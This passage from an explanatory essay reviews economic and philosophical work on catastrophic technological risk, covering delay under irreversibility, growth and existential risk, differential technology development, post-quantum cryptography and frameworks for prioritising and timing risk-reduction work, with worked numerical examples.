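Little evidence supports the estimate of how much spending reduces the risk. If spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk, with the rest of the baseline unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones accepts that spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. His calculation is therefore a stronger argument for finding out which safety measures work than for any particular budget.

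### When harm cannot be undone

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it makes the technology no safer, provided people learn something in the meantime. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). Jones summarises their result as showing that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are partly irreversible.

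A small example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a company has engineered a soil microbe that raises crop yields. There is an 80 percent chance that it is harmless and worth 100, and a 20 percent chance that it permanently damages the soil, at a loss of 300. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a year of trials would reveal whether it is harmful, and the delay would reduce its benefits by 5, then testing first and releasing it only if it is harmless is worth 0.8 × 95 = 76 on average.

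If the company could recall a harmful microbe after losing only 10, releasing it now would be worth 78, slightly more than testing. Delay is therefore justified only when harm is hard to reverse and waiting provides information. If the trials revealed nothing, waiting a year would postpone the same gamble and lower its value from 20 to 16.

Some harms appear only when a technology is in wide use. A regulator can learn about them by allowing the technology in a few places first, which is a reason to adopt it slowly instead of halting it completely. This works for a microbe that stays where farmers put it, but much less well for a danger that could spread everywhere from its first appearance, such as an engineered virus.

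### Growing rich enough to be careful

In Jones's model, society faces no risk of extinction if it refuses the AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world that is already dangerous because nuclear weapons exist and people can engineer pathogens. If all progress stopped, that danger would persist, and catastrophe would eventually become close to certain.

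Suppose a society needs 100 years to reach a level of technology at which it is safe, and faces a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year until then. Its total risk is 18 percent. If it progresses 25 percent faster, it needs only 80 years and the total risk falls to 15 percent. Faster progress also lowers the total risk if the annual risk first rises with technology, because the society spends less time at every level. If there is no safe level ahead, catastrophe is certain at any speed, though faster progress may bring it sooner.

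Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safe level because they see safety as a luxury. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard rate. While society is poor, it gains a lot from extra consumption, so it adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive. As it grows richer, it gains less from consuming more and has more to lose, so it gives up a growing share of what it could consume. The hazard rate rises, peaks and then falls, following the same inverted U that some economists expect for pollution as countries grow richer.

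This works only if η is above 1. Otherwise the hazard rate does not fall fast enough, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. A high η therefore allows growth to lead to safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, whereas in Jones's model it makes society refuse most gambles on growth.

In one simulation, the hazard rate is now about 0.1 percent a year and peaks roughly 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. An immediate jump of ten years in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a modest gain for such an enormous advance. The gain comes entirely from skipping a decade of risk, so safety measures that removed the same decade's risk directly would do just as much.

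There is some evidence that people buy more safety as they get richer. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) notes that the share of spending and research that goes to health has been rising, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has risen sharply since 1970. But health care mainly protects the person who receives it, so a society could spend heavily on hospitals and still neglect shared protections such as the pathogen detection network.

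The result also depends on policy responding to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. The hazard rate is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, the hazard rate falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology grows faster, in proportion to time to the power of 1.5, the yearly risks add up without limit and catastrophe becomes certain.

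Actual policy probably lies between the planner's and the fixed schedule. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and rival states may keep deploying dangerous technologies however rich they become. According to a *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model partly because real societies may not behave optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing down reduces total risk only if policy fails severely and for a long time. That may be correct within their model, but they don't measure how badly policy is failing now.

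Step risks, which come from introducing a new technology rather than from living with it afterwards, weaken the argument further. If each introduction carries a fixed risk, going through the same series faster leaves the total risk unchanged, and only stopping before the dangerous technologies reduces it. Faster progress raises the total if introducing two technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them one after the other. Well-chosen policy can still favour speed, because some protections cover many experiments. Wastewater monitoring can check for leaks from ten laboratories as easily as from one, although each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

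In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. Above it, a society again has to give up some safety to consume more. Their argument is about the overall pace of progress, and they accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might reduce pandemic risk more than changing that pace would.

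### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy puts numbers on the narrower question of whether a philanthropist should pay to make science as a whole more productive. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this benefit against the danger that advances in biology will soon allow more people to design deadly viruses.

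He bases his estimate of that danger on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts on the risks in question. They debated in groups and revised their forecasts. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 1.5 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, and the experts' median was 8 percent.

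Even the experts' estimate of the risk does not justify slowing science if the worst outcome is a pandemic from which civilisation recovers. Clancy calculates that the benefits of science outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to yearly mortality. The experts' medians imply about a 0.35 percent chance of such a pandemic each year between 2030 and 2050, so these pandemics would have to kill more than 40 percent of humanity on average to reach that threshold.

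The possibility of extinction changes the result. The yearly extinction risk Clancy derives from the experts' forecasts is 140 times the one he derives from the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figure makes accelerating science harmful on balance if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If the expected loss is the risk multiplied by the value of the future, the superforecasters' figure raises that threshold to at least 14,000 years. Someone who expected humanity to last another 500 years at today's level of welfare would therefore oppose faster science if they accepted the experts' forecasts, but support it if they accepted the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but nobody can yet check either group's long-range forecasts.

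Faster science might also shorten the dangerous period by bringing defences sooner, an argument Clancy calls "racing to safety". The experts' median forecasts give it some support, since they imply that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic drops from about 0.35 percent before 2050 to about 0.05 percent afterwards. The superforecasters' medians imply almost no decline, from about 0.06 to 0.05 percent. Neither pattern shows that science would cause the decline, and medians for different dates may come from different people.

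Clancy also describes a case in which speed would be harmful. AI companies might be on course to develop strong defences against bioweapons independently of academic biology. Funding faster biology would then bring forward the weapons but not the defences. The argument for racing to safety requires the same acceleration to bring both forward.

### The assumption behind each answer

| Model | Answer | Assumption that matters most |
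|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a safer transition | Wait 32 years in the example, or not at all if only people now alive count | How fast safety work reduces the risk, and whose deaths count |
| Jones on adopting AI | With 10 percent growth, accept a risk of 35 percent when η is close to 1 and 4.9 percent when it is 2 | How quickly extra consumption loses value, and whether AI lengthens lives |
| Jones on safety spending | Spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year in the baseline case | How much risk the money removes |
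| Acemoglu and Lensman | Delay can be best | Harm is hard to reverse |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Some growth is safer than none | Standing still is dangerous, and richer societies buy enough safety |
| Clancy | Faster science is good on the superforecasters' figures and doubtful on the experts' | The risk of extinction, and the value of the long-run future |

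## Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

Models of faster or slower progress mostly treat technology as a single quantity that advances at one speed. But research budgets fund particular technologies, such as vaccines, gene synthesis or reactor designs, and some of these make others less dangerous. Differential technology development means delaying risky technologies and advancing the ones that reduce their risks, so that the protective technologies arrive first. Someone can favour this approach without knowing the best overall pace of progress, as long as the order of arrival matters and people can change it.

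### Why timing matters if everything arrives eventually

One reason to focus on the order in which technologies arrive is that it may be impossible to keep a technology out of the world forever. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. It is about capabilities, so it doesn't depend on any particular machine being built. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, another line of research may reach it, or general advances may make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. For example, a government might refuse to fund a method of building viruses from scratch, but cheaper gene synthesis could make it possible anyway.

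Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort, or it might be within reach and still never be developed. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, adds that the conjecture can't be strictly true, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts while matter and time are finite. He thinks this hardly matters in practice, where the question is whether a civilisation could obtain a capability when someone in it, perhaps a single person or a small group, wants it. His examples, which include Leonardo's sketch of a flying machine centuries before the helicopter, are all ideas that someone eventually realised, so they don't show how many never will be.

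A technology can arrive long after it becomes feasible. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although workshops in his own time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. The conjecture allows for such delays, and for people obtaining a capability but never using it.

Researchers often object that cutting funds for a risky field is futile because someone else will do the work. Bostrom answers them in a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted in *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the idea. He points out that scientists almost never use this argument against increases in their own funding, though it applies equally well there. Self-interest may partly explain this. A country may also reason that it will suffer the harm no matter who develops the technology, so it might as well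 get the inventor's benefit. Bostrom replies that funding can still affect when a technology arrives, who develops it and under what conditions.

The risk of catastrophe can depend heavily on how long a dangerous technology is available before the defence against it. Suppose a method of making dangerous pathogens will become widely available in 20 years and a broad defence against them in 30, and each year in between carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk over those ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. If funders bring the defence forward by four years and regulators delay the danger by two, the gap shrinks to four years and the risk falls to 3.9 percent, although both technologies still arrive. Bringing both forward by five years would leave the risk at 9.6 percent. Making all progress 25 percent faster would move the dates to 16 and 24 years from now, an eight-year gap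 with a risk of 7.7 percent. General speed therefore helps in this example, but much less than advancing the defence and delaying the danger.

Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. Doctors in China were inoculating people against smallpox by 1549, and perhaps centuries earlier, so he sees no strong reason why protection had to come after the voyages. If it had come first, the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas might have killed far fewer people. He also suggests that if space rockets had preceded nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements on other planets that could survive a nuclear war. This example is less convincing, because the first nuclear powers would also have had long-range missiles to carry their bombs.

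### How the principle developed

The impulse is much older than the term. Sandberg traces it to the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States period. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours, and taught cities to withstand sieges in the hope of making aggression impractical.

The modern term, "differential technological development", comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argues that any ban on a commercially attractive technology will sometimes be broken, at least if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere. He therefore proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce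 the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

Bostrom considers work neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally. He makes an exception for work by "countries we identify as responsible", whose lead over potential enemies he counts as an advantage. Most countries with a weapons laboratory would presumably identify themselves as responsible, and so could claim the exception for their own work.

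Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) brought the idea into innovation policy in *Differential technology development*. They propose looking across a portfolio of technologies for chances to reduce a specific risk by changing the relative timing of innovations. The original 2022 text presented this as a principle of responsible innovation, a field that had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. The December 2023 revision more modestly describes the approach as one lens for generating policies, which governments should then assess more fully. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), calls the approach risk-sensitive innovation, but still includes delaying or halting some technologies as well as advancing others.

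The question has changed along with the name. Bostrom's 2002 wording requires us to judge whether a technology is dangerous or beneficial, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues ask whether it reduces a particular risk, which it might do even if it were harmful in other ways.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

A technology can reduce the risk from another technology in three ways. The examples in the table are Sandberg's.

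| Kind | How it reduces the risk | Example from energy or transport | Example from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at a fossil fuel power station | Weak points deliberately built into a pathogen that researchers have made more dangerous |
| Defensive | Leaves the risky technology as it is but reduces the harm | Seat belts and airbags | A universal vaccine against a whole class of pathogens |
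| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels | Non-viral delivery in place of vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals |

The boundaries are loose, since a seat belt is part of the car, but the distinction helps funders look for options. If nobody can make a pathogen experiment safe, a vaccine may still limit the damage from an accident, or researchers may be able to answer the same question with a different experiment.

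Safety technologies often fail when they arrive late. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed the locks for years and that officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Security works better when engineers build it into a system from the start.

A substitute can also replace one danger with another. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) mentions the switch in refrigerators from ammonia to CFCs. Ammonia is poisonous, so the change made kitchens safer, but CFCs turned out to destroy the ozone layer and needed substitutes themselves. Organisms with an altered genetic code could pose a similar problem. They should be unable to exchange genes with natural life, which would help contain them, but Sandberg warns that designers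 must also make sure they don't outcompete natural life.

### Predicting whether a technology lowers risk

To change the order deliberately, people must be able to predict what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Inventors and officials have made some poor predictions about the military effects of new technologies. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

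Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature. Physicists knew long before the first atomic bomb that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and making a pathogen more transmissible clearly creates a risk of accidents and misuse. Steady trends also help, as when the falling cost of DNA sequencing gives early warning that people will find it almost impossible to keep their genomes private. When a technology spreads slowly, people can observe the harm and respond, as they did with cars.

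The protective technology also has to work, and Sandberg borrows three tests for this from Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who studied when technology can solve social problems. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it has worked, and it should improve on an existing technical core. A new vaccine made with an established method meets all three. Human enhancement tends to fail the second because people disagree about what would count as success. General-purpose technologies are even harder to judge because they have so many indirect effects.

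These tests can also help identify useful projects. If the worry about gene editing is that mistakes can't be undone, one useful project is to develop a way to undo them. The US defence research agency DARPA has funded such work through its Safe Genes programme, which aims to control, block and reverse gene editing, and to clean up after edited genes are released.

### Changing when a technology arrives

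The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought nuclear weapons and the moon landing forward by a decade or more. Sandberg considers them poor models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was supported because of an arms race. Smaller sums can make a difference in neglected fields, where the first studies often produce the largest gains. But some technologies need years of investment before they improve quickly, so a funder who expects early results may give up too soon.

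Sandberg prefers accelerating protective technologies to delaying dangerous ones, partly because no known ban has held completely. A protective project can also go ahead with a single willing funder, and researchers welcome new money but resist threats to their existing funding. This last advantage disappears when the budget is fixed, because each new grant then takes money from other researchers.

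Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to locks, which don't stop a determined burglar but still leave people better off. He suggests that opposition to nuclear power raised costs enough to keep companies from exploring some reactor designs, even without a direct ban. A technology's commercial potential therefore depends partly on public attitudes. Control of a bottleneck can also delay a technology. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen expects others to match the machines eventually, but thinks it could take them well over a decade.

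A funder also has to consider which protections would arrive without help. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had three crashes in its first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen argues that markets are good at providing safety when the danger to customers is immediate and obvious. They do much worse when harm is slow, widespread or hard to measure, so public or charitable money is likely to add more in those cases.

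### Solar power as a substitute

Solar power is a substitute that people advanced on purpose. Sandberg says that the early motive was concern about running out of fossil fuels, with pollution and climate change becoming stronger reasons later. Solar electricity was uncompetitive at first, but governments and companies kept working on it. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total volume shipped, a pattern known as Swanson's law. After n doublings, a module that started at price P₀ costs

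P = P₀ × 0.8^n.

Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in volume, cut the price by 89 percent.

Suppose that modules cost four times the price at which they would displace coal. If each doubling of cumulative shipments cuts the cost by 20 percent, closing the gap takes about 6.2 doublings, since 0.8^6.2 is about 0.25. Cumulative shipments must therefore reach about 74 times their current total. This takes a little over 16 years if the total grows by 30 percent a year, and just under 13 if subsidies raise the growth to 40 percent. The subsidies bring the cheap substitute forward by between three and four years, and countries that paid nothing can use it too.

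The calculation assumes that larger volumes cause lower prices. There are good reasons to expect this, since manufacturers gain practice, standardise parts and improve designs as they produce more. But if prices fell at a steady yearly rate for unrelated reasons while shipments grew exponentially, the data would show the same 20 percent price drop with each doubling of volume. Subsidising sales would then not lower prices any sooner, and funding research might achieve more.

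Solar power became cheap long after fossil fuels were in use around the world, which fits the 2022 working paper's claim that the approach can help even late in a harmful technology's spread. Climate damage builds up gradually, and each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided still helps. A defence that arrived late in an engineered pandemic might do much less good. Cheap panels reduce emissions only to the extent that they replace fossil fuels rather than add to total energy use.

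### Encryption before quantum computers

Post-quantum cryptography is a defence that people are building before the danger exists. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that browsers, banks and governments use to agree on secret keys and sign messages. Sandberg says nearly all current encryption would fail. Methods that use a single shared key are less exposed, but they often depend on public-key methods to exchange that key. The replacements rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm can solve quickly. Sandberg describes the US National Security Agency, Google and others as racing to put them in place in time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for them in August 2024.

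Post-quantum cryptography suits this approach unusually well. Experts could foresee the danger because it follows directly from what a quantum computer can do. The defence acts on the cause of the problem and runs on ordinary computers. Cryptographers can test it by trying to break it, and organisations with secrets have their own reasons to pay for it.

But the defence has to arrive well before the quantum computer, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose a health service must keep patient records secret for 25 years and needs 10 years to replace its systems. A message sent just before the replacement is complete must stay secret for another 25 years, so the service has to start 35 years before a capable quantum computer exists. If the computer is only 20 years away, the service is 15 years late, and an eavesdropper who records what it sends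 by the old method over the next decade will be able to read those records before their 25 years are up.

### Technologies that resist classification

Encryption that withstands quantum computers is clearly protective, but Nielsen doubts that many other important technologies are so easy to classify. He finds that thoughtful, well-informed people often think the answer is obvious, yet give opposite answers.

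A missile shield protects its owner much better if the owner attacks first. Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, and one builds a shield that stops 80 percent of incoming missiles. If the other attacks first with everything it has, 20 missiles get through, which is still a catastrophe. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 90 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the rival can fire only 10 in return, and 2 get through. Critics of the shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s feared that it would make an American first strike more likely and might provoke the Soviet Union into something rash.

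Nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate are difficult to classify as protective or dangerous, because they can destroy a country but are meant to deter anyone from starting a nuclear war. Whether they make the world safer depends on their owner's doctrine and institutions, the owner's relations with other countries, and how easily it could use the same weapons to attack first.

Even vaccines can help an attacker, who might immunise its own population before spreading a disease or withhold the vaccine from an enemy. Nielsen still thinks vaccines reduce risk overall. Opinion is more evenly divided on geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate. Some see it as protection against global warming, while the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten food supplies. In 2019, Bostrom advised against developing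 forms of geoengineering that would allow individuals to alter the climate drastically on their own.

In most of these cases, the effect depends on how an opponent or owner uses or responds to the technology. A rival state may respond to a missile shield by building more missiles, but stockpiling vaccines doesn't make a natural virus more likely to appear. Classification should therefore be more reliable for protections against accidents and natural disease than for protections against rivals. This agrees with Sandberg's advice to favour technologies with mainly direct effects, but it leaves out many protections against wars and deliberate attacks, which are among the most serious risks.

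Sandbrink and colleagues offer another reply, which is to focus on specific risks. A missile shield might reduce the damage from an accidental launch and also make a deliberate first strike more likely. Describing these effects separately makes the disagreement clearer than arguing over whether the shield is "defensive". But a funder still has to decide which effect is larger, and this is what Nielsen's well-informed people disagree about. Sandberg suggests that people disagree more about whether a technology is good or bad than about what makes it safer. That seems right for aircraft engineering but doubtful for missile defence.

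Nielsen doesn't reject the principle. He recommends that people with different views regularly make independent assessments of each line of work. He also suggests trying prediction markets and studying which past technologies had surprising consequences. A technology's design sometimes matters more than its general category. Brain-computer interfaces, for example, might help people keep up with advanced AI, or they might give companies and governments influence over people's thoughts. Nielsen expects the outcome to depend on choices such as who owns the devices, how secure they are and whether there are open-source versions.

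He also objects that the principle relies on more technology to solve the problems technology causes, which shifts power towards people with technical expertise. Bostrom's 2002 paper does recommend peace, international cooperation and support for democratic traditions. But it also recommends pursuing surveillance vigorously, because it could make regulation easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, since governments can use it for tyranny.

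### Whether superintelligence counts as protection

*Existential Risks* also lists superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, whichever technology came first. If superintelligence arrived before advanced nanotechnology, it could speed up the development of defences against nanotechnological weapons, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

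Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 20 percent risk without superintelligent help and 5 percent with it. The total risk is then 28 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) if nanotechnology comes first and 14.5 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) if superintelligence does.

The argument depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous whether it arrives early or late. If developing superintelligence first left less time for safety research and raised its risk to 30 percent, the total risk would be 33.5 percent, and nanotechnology should come first instead. Nielsen questions another assumption, that superintelligence would help defenders more than attackers. If it helped attackers more, it would make nanotechnology more dangerous.

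He thinks that few people in 2024 would classify work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, and wonders how much such classifications depend on which danger gets public attention. In 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. Yet he finds it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop other protections. Sandberg notes that people who work on AI safety still disagree about whether the world's other dangers are a reason to reach safe superintelligence sooner.

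For AI, Sandberg would accelerate alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He considers it more promising than isolating the systems, since many of their most valuable uses require contact with the world. Whether alignment belongs among the technologies to accelerate is also uncertain. Nielsen has argued that some alignment and safety research has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. He adds that one developer building a safe system would not stop another from building an unsafe one.

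### When defence cannot keep up

Since 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a related strategy called defensive acceleration. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) summarises it as investing heavily in defensive technologies to counter offensive uses. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon. They are pessimistic about the strategy because some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. They also expect developers to release highly capable AI models openly, which could help malicious people build such weapons.

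Defence is harder when there are several dangers at once. Suppose any of ten threats could cause a global catastrophe, and an adequate defence against each has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten defences arrive in time is only 35 percent. Raising each chance to 99 percent raises the overall chance to 90 percent.

Defences that work against many threats improve these odds. Good protective equipment, for example, could help against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. A defence can also be worth having even if it sometimes fails, as long as its failures don't cause an existential catastrophe. Even so, defenders might fall behind in at least one important field, which would be enough for Barnett and Scher's objection to hold.

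Where attackers and defenders need the same capability, developers may be able to give it to defenders first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes this for AI systems skilled in computer security. Its options range from promoting access to denying it by default, and it discusses which defenders should receive help, including critical organisations with weak security. An AI system that finds software flaws is useful to both sides, but defenders who have it three months early can repair some flaws before attackers find them. A hospital without the staff to install the repairs would gain little from early access, though.

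The doubt about defence applies more strongly to acceleration alone than to Bostrom's original principle, which also includes delay. *Existential Risks* discusses a case in which dangerous self-replicating machines are much easier to build than any reliable defence against them. Bostrom concludes that the only option is to stop the technology from spreading until countermeasures are in place, and he would allow force against a country that refused to cooperate. If no adequate defence is possible, the delay has to be permanent, and the completion conjecture implies that a permanent delay will fail as long as research continues. Sandberg thinks this danger gives people good reason to act together to keep the conjecture from coming true.

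## Ranking and timing work that pays off decades later

Someone who has decided which kinds of technology to favour still has more projects than they can fund. A detection network, a universal vaccine and better screening of gene synthesis orders might all reduce the same danger, and each could start now or in ten years. Researchers have proposed several methods for ranking and timing such work, and some require much more knowledge of the future than others.

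### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed comparing problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these into three ratios, which multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar).

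The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. When the ratios are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving good done per dollar. The table compares two problems using invented figures.

| | Detecting new pathogens | Delivering existing vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years of life saved annually if solved | 1 million | 4 million |
| Share of the problem that doubling the budget would solve | 5% | 10% |
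| Current annual budget | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Budget increase from an extra $1 million | 5% | 0.05% |
| Share of the problem that $1 million solves | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Healthy years saved by $1 million | 2,500 | 200 |

Vaccine delivery is four times as important as detection and twice as tractable. But detection is 100 times as neglected, so an extra million dollars does 12.5 times as much good there.

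80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that people can add scores instead of multiplying. Detection leads by about 2.2 points. The result depends on how broadly someone defines a problem. For example, malaria scores better than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of global health.

Distant benefits are harder to score because they have to be measured in the same unit as near-term ones. On 80,000 Hours' scale, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.001 percent counts the same as saving a million years of healthy life annually. The organisation calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and sensitive to people's values. Someone who thought extinction risk deserved a tenth of that weight would score every project that works by reducing it two points lower.

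### When the crowded problem is the better choice

Neglectedness is a reason to prioritise a problem only if returns diminish, so that the first people to work on it take the easiest opportunities. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that some work, such as inventing a vaccine or eliminating an infectious disease, produces almost nothing until it is finished. Suppose two vaccines each need $100 million, and donors have given $95 million to one and $5 million to the other. Another $5 million would increase funding for the first by about 5 percent and for the second by 100 percent, so the second looks about 19 times as neglected. But the money would complete the first vaccine and leave the second $90 million short.

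Early work can also make later work more productive, for example by showing which treatments are worth testing. 80,000 Hours replies that whole problems usually have diminishing returns, and that increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation. That may be true on average, but a detection network could easily be an exception, since a few isolated laboratories might miss most outbreaks.

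One remedy is to estimate how much the next dollar would achieve compared with the average dollar needed to solve the whole problem. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) call this ratio leverage. If solving a problem would cost $100 million and the next million would solve 3 percent of it, the leverage is 3. If returns are constant, leverage is 1 however much others have spent.

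According to *Neglectedness is not enough*, the neglectedness heuristic works only when the cause of the neglect is unrelated to the problem's relevance or tractability. If governments ignore pathogen detection because foreigners would get most of the benefit, a donor who cares about foreigners has found an opportunity, but if they ignore it because their scientists expect it to fail, the donor has reason to doubt it too.

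### How long an effect lasts

Estimating importance is difficult when most of the benefit lies decades ahead. MacAskill and colleagues divide the value that an action adds through some feature of the world, such as a law or an institution, into three factors:

- Significance is the average value per year over the extra years for which the feature exists because of the action.
- Persistence is how long the feature lasts in total if the action happens.
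- Contingency is the fraction of that time for which the feature would otherwise have been absent.

A campaign's added value is the good its change does each year, multiplied by the number of years the change lasts and by the fraction of those years that depend on the campaign. Suppose a campaign persuades governments in 2030 to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, and the rule lasts until 2070 and does 5 units of good a year. If governments would have adopted it in 2040 anyway, the campaign accounts for only 10 of the 40 years, so its value is 5 × 40 × 0.25 = 50. Another campaign wins a minor rule that does only 2 units of good a year for 40 years, but nobody else would have proposed it. That campaign is worth 2 × 40 × 1 = 80.

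Significance covers only the extra years, which matters when the value changes over time. If screening did 1 unit of good a year in the 2030s and far more later, the first campaign would be worth only 10 units, because screening would have been in place by the more valuable decades anyway. Ord makes a similar point about the inventors of agriculture, whose discovery persisted but had low contingency.

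When the factors are uncertain, averaging each one separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose an institution that would not otherwise exist has an even chance of doing 1 unit of good a year for 10 years or 10 units a year for 100 years. Multiplying the average yearly value by the average duration gives 5.5 × 55, or about 303. The correct expected value is halfway between 10 and 1,000, which is 505. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this mistake by defining significance as the expected added value divided by the expected added time.

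### Working now or later

A project's value can also depend heavily on its timing. Regulators face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know little about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, changing it has become expensive or impossible. *Do not only apply precaution afterwards*, an article from the Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch technology assessment institute, gives plastic as an example. Plastic waste is now a huge problem, but so many production chains depend on plastic that phasing it out is difficult.

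People trying to reduce catastrophic risks face a similar choice. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives nearsightedness as the main reason to wait. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may discover that it was the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thinks specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

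Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Course setting, or checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction, helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as training or better management, brings benefits in all the years that follow. Growth increases the labour available later, so an hour spent recruiting might eventually yield a hundred hours of work. Ord also mentions serial depth, which means that some research has stages that must be completed in order, though he is least sure how early this requires people to start.

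He therefore recommended concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks until later. Money, influence and trained people are especially useful early because they can be redirected as the dangers become clearer. But he accepted that some specific research has to come early, if only to find out whether a risk is credible.

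A danger that comes early will not wait for this preparation. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, points out that many people will have the chance to work on late dangers, but only those working now can prepare for early ones. He compares safety research for AI that arrives within 20 years with research for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He assumes that each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, which makes an extra unit of work worth less the more work others will do. The relative value of early-scenario work is then

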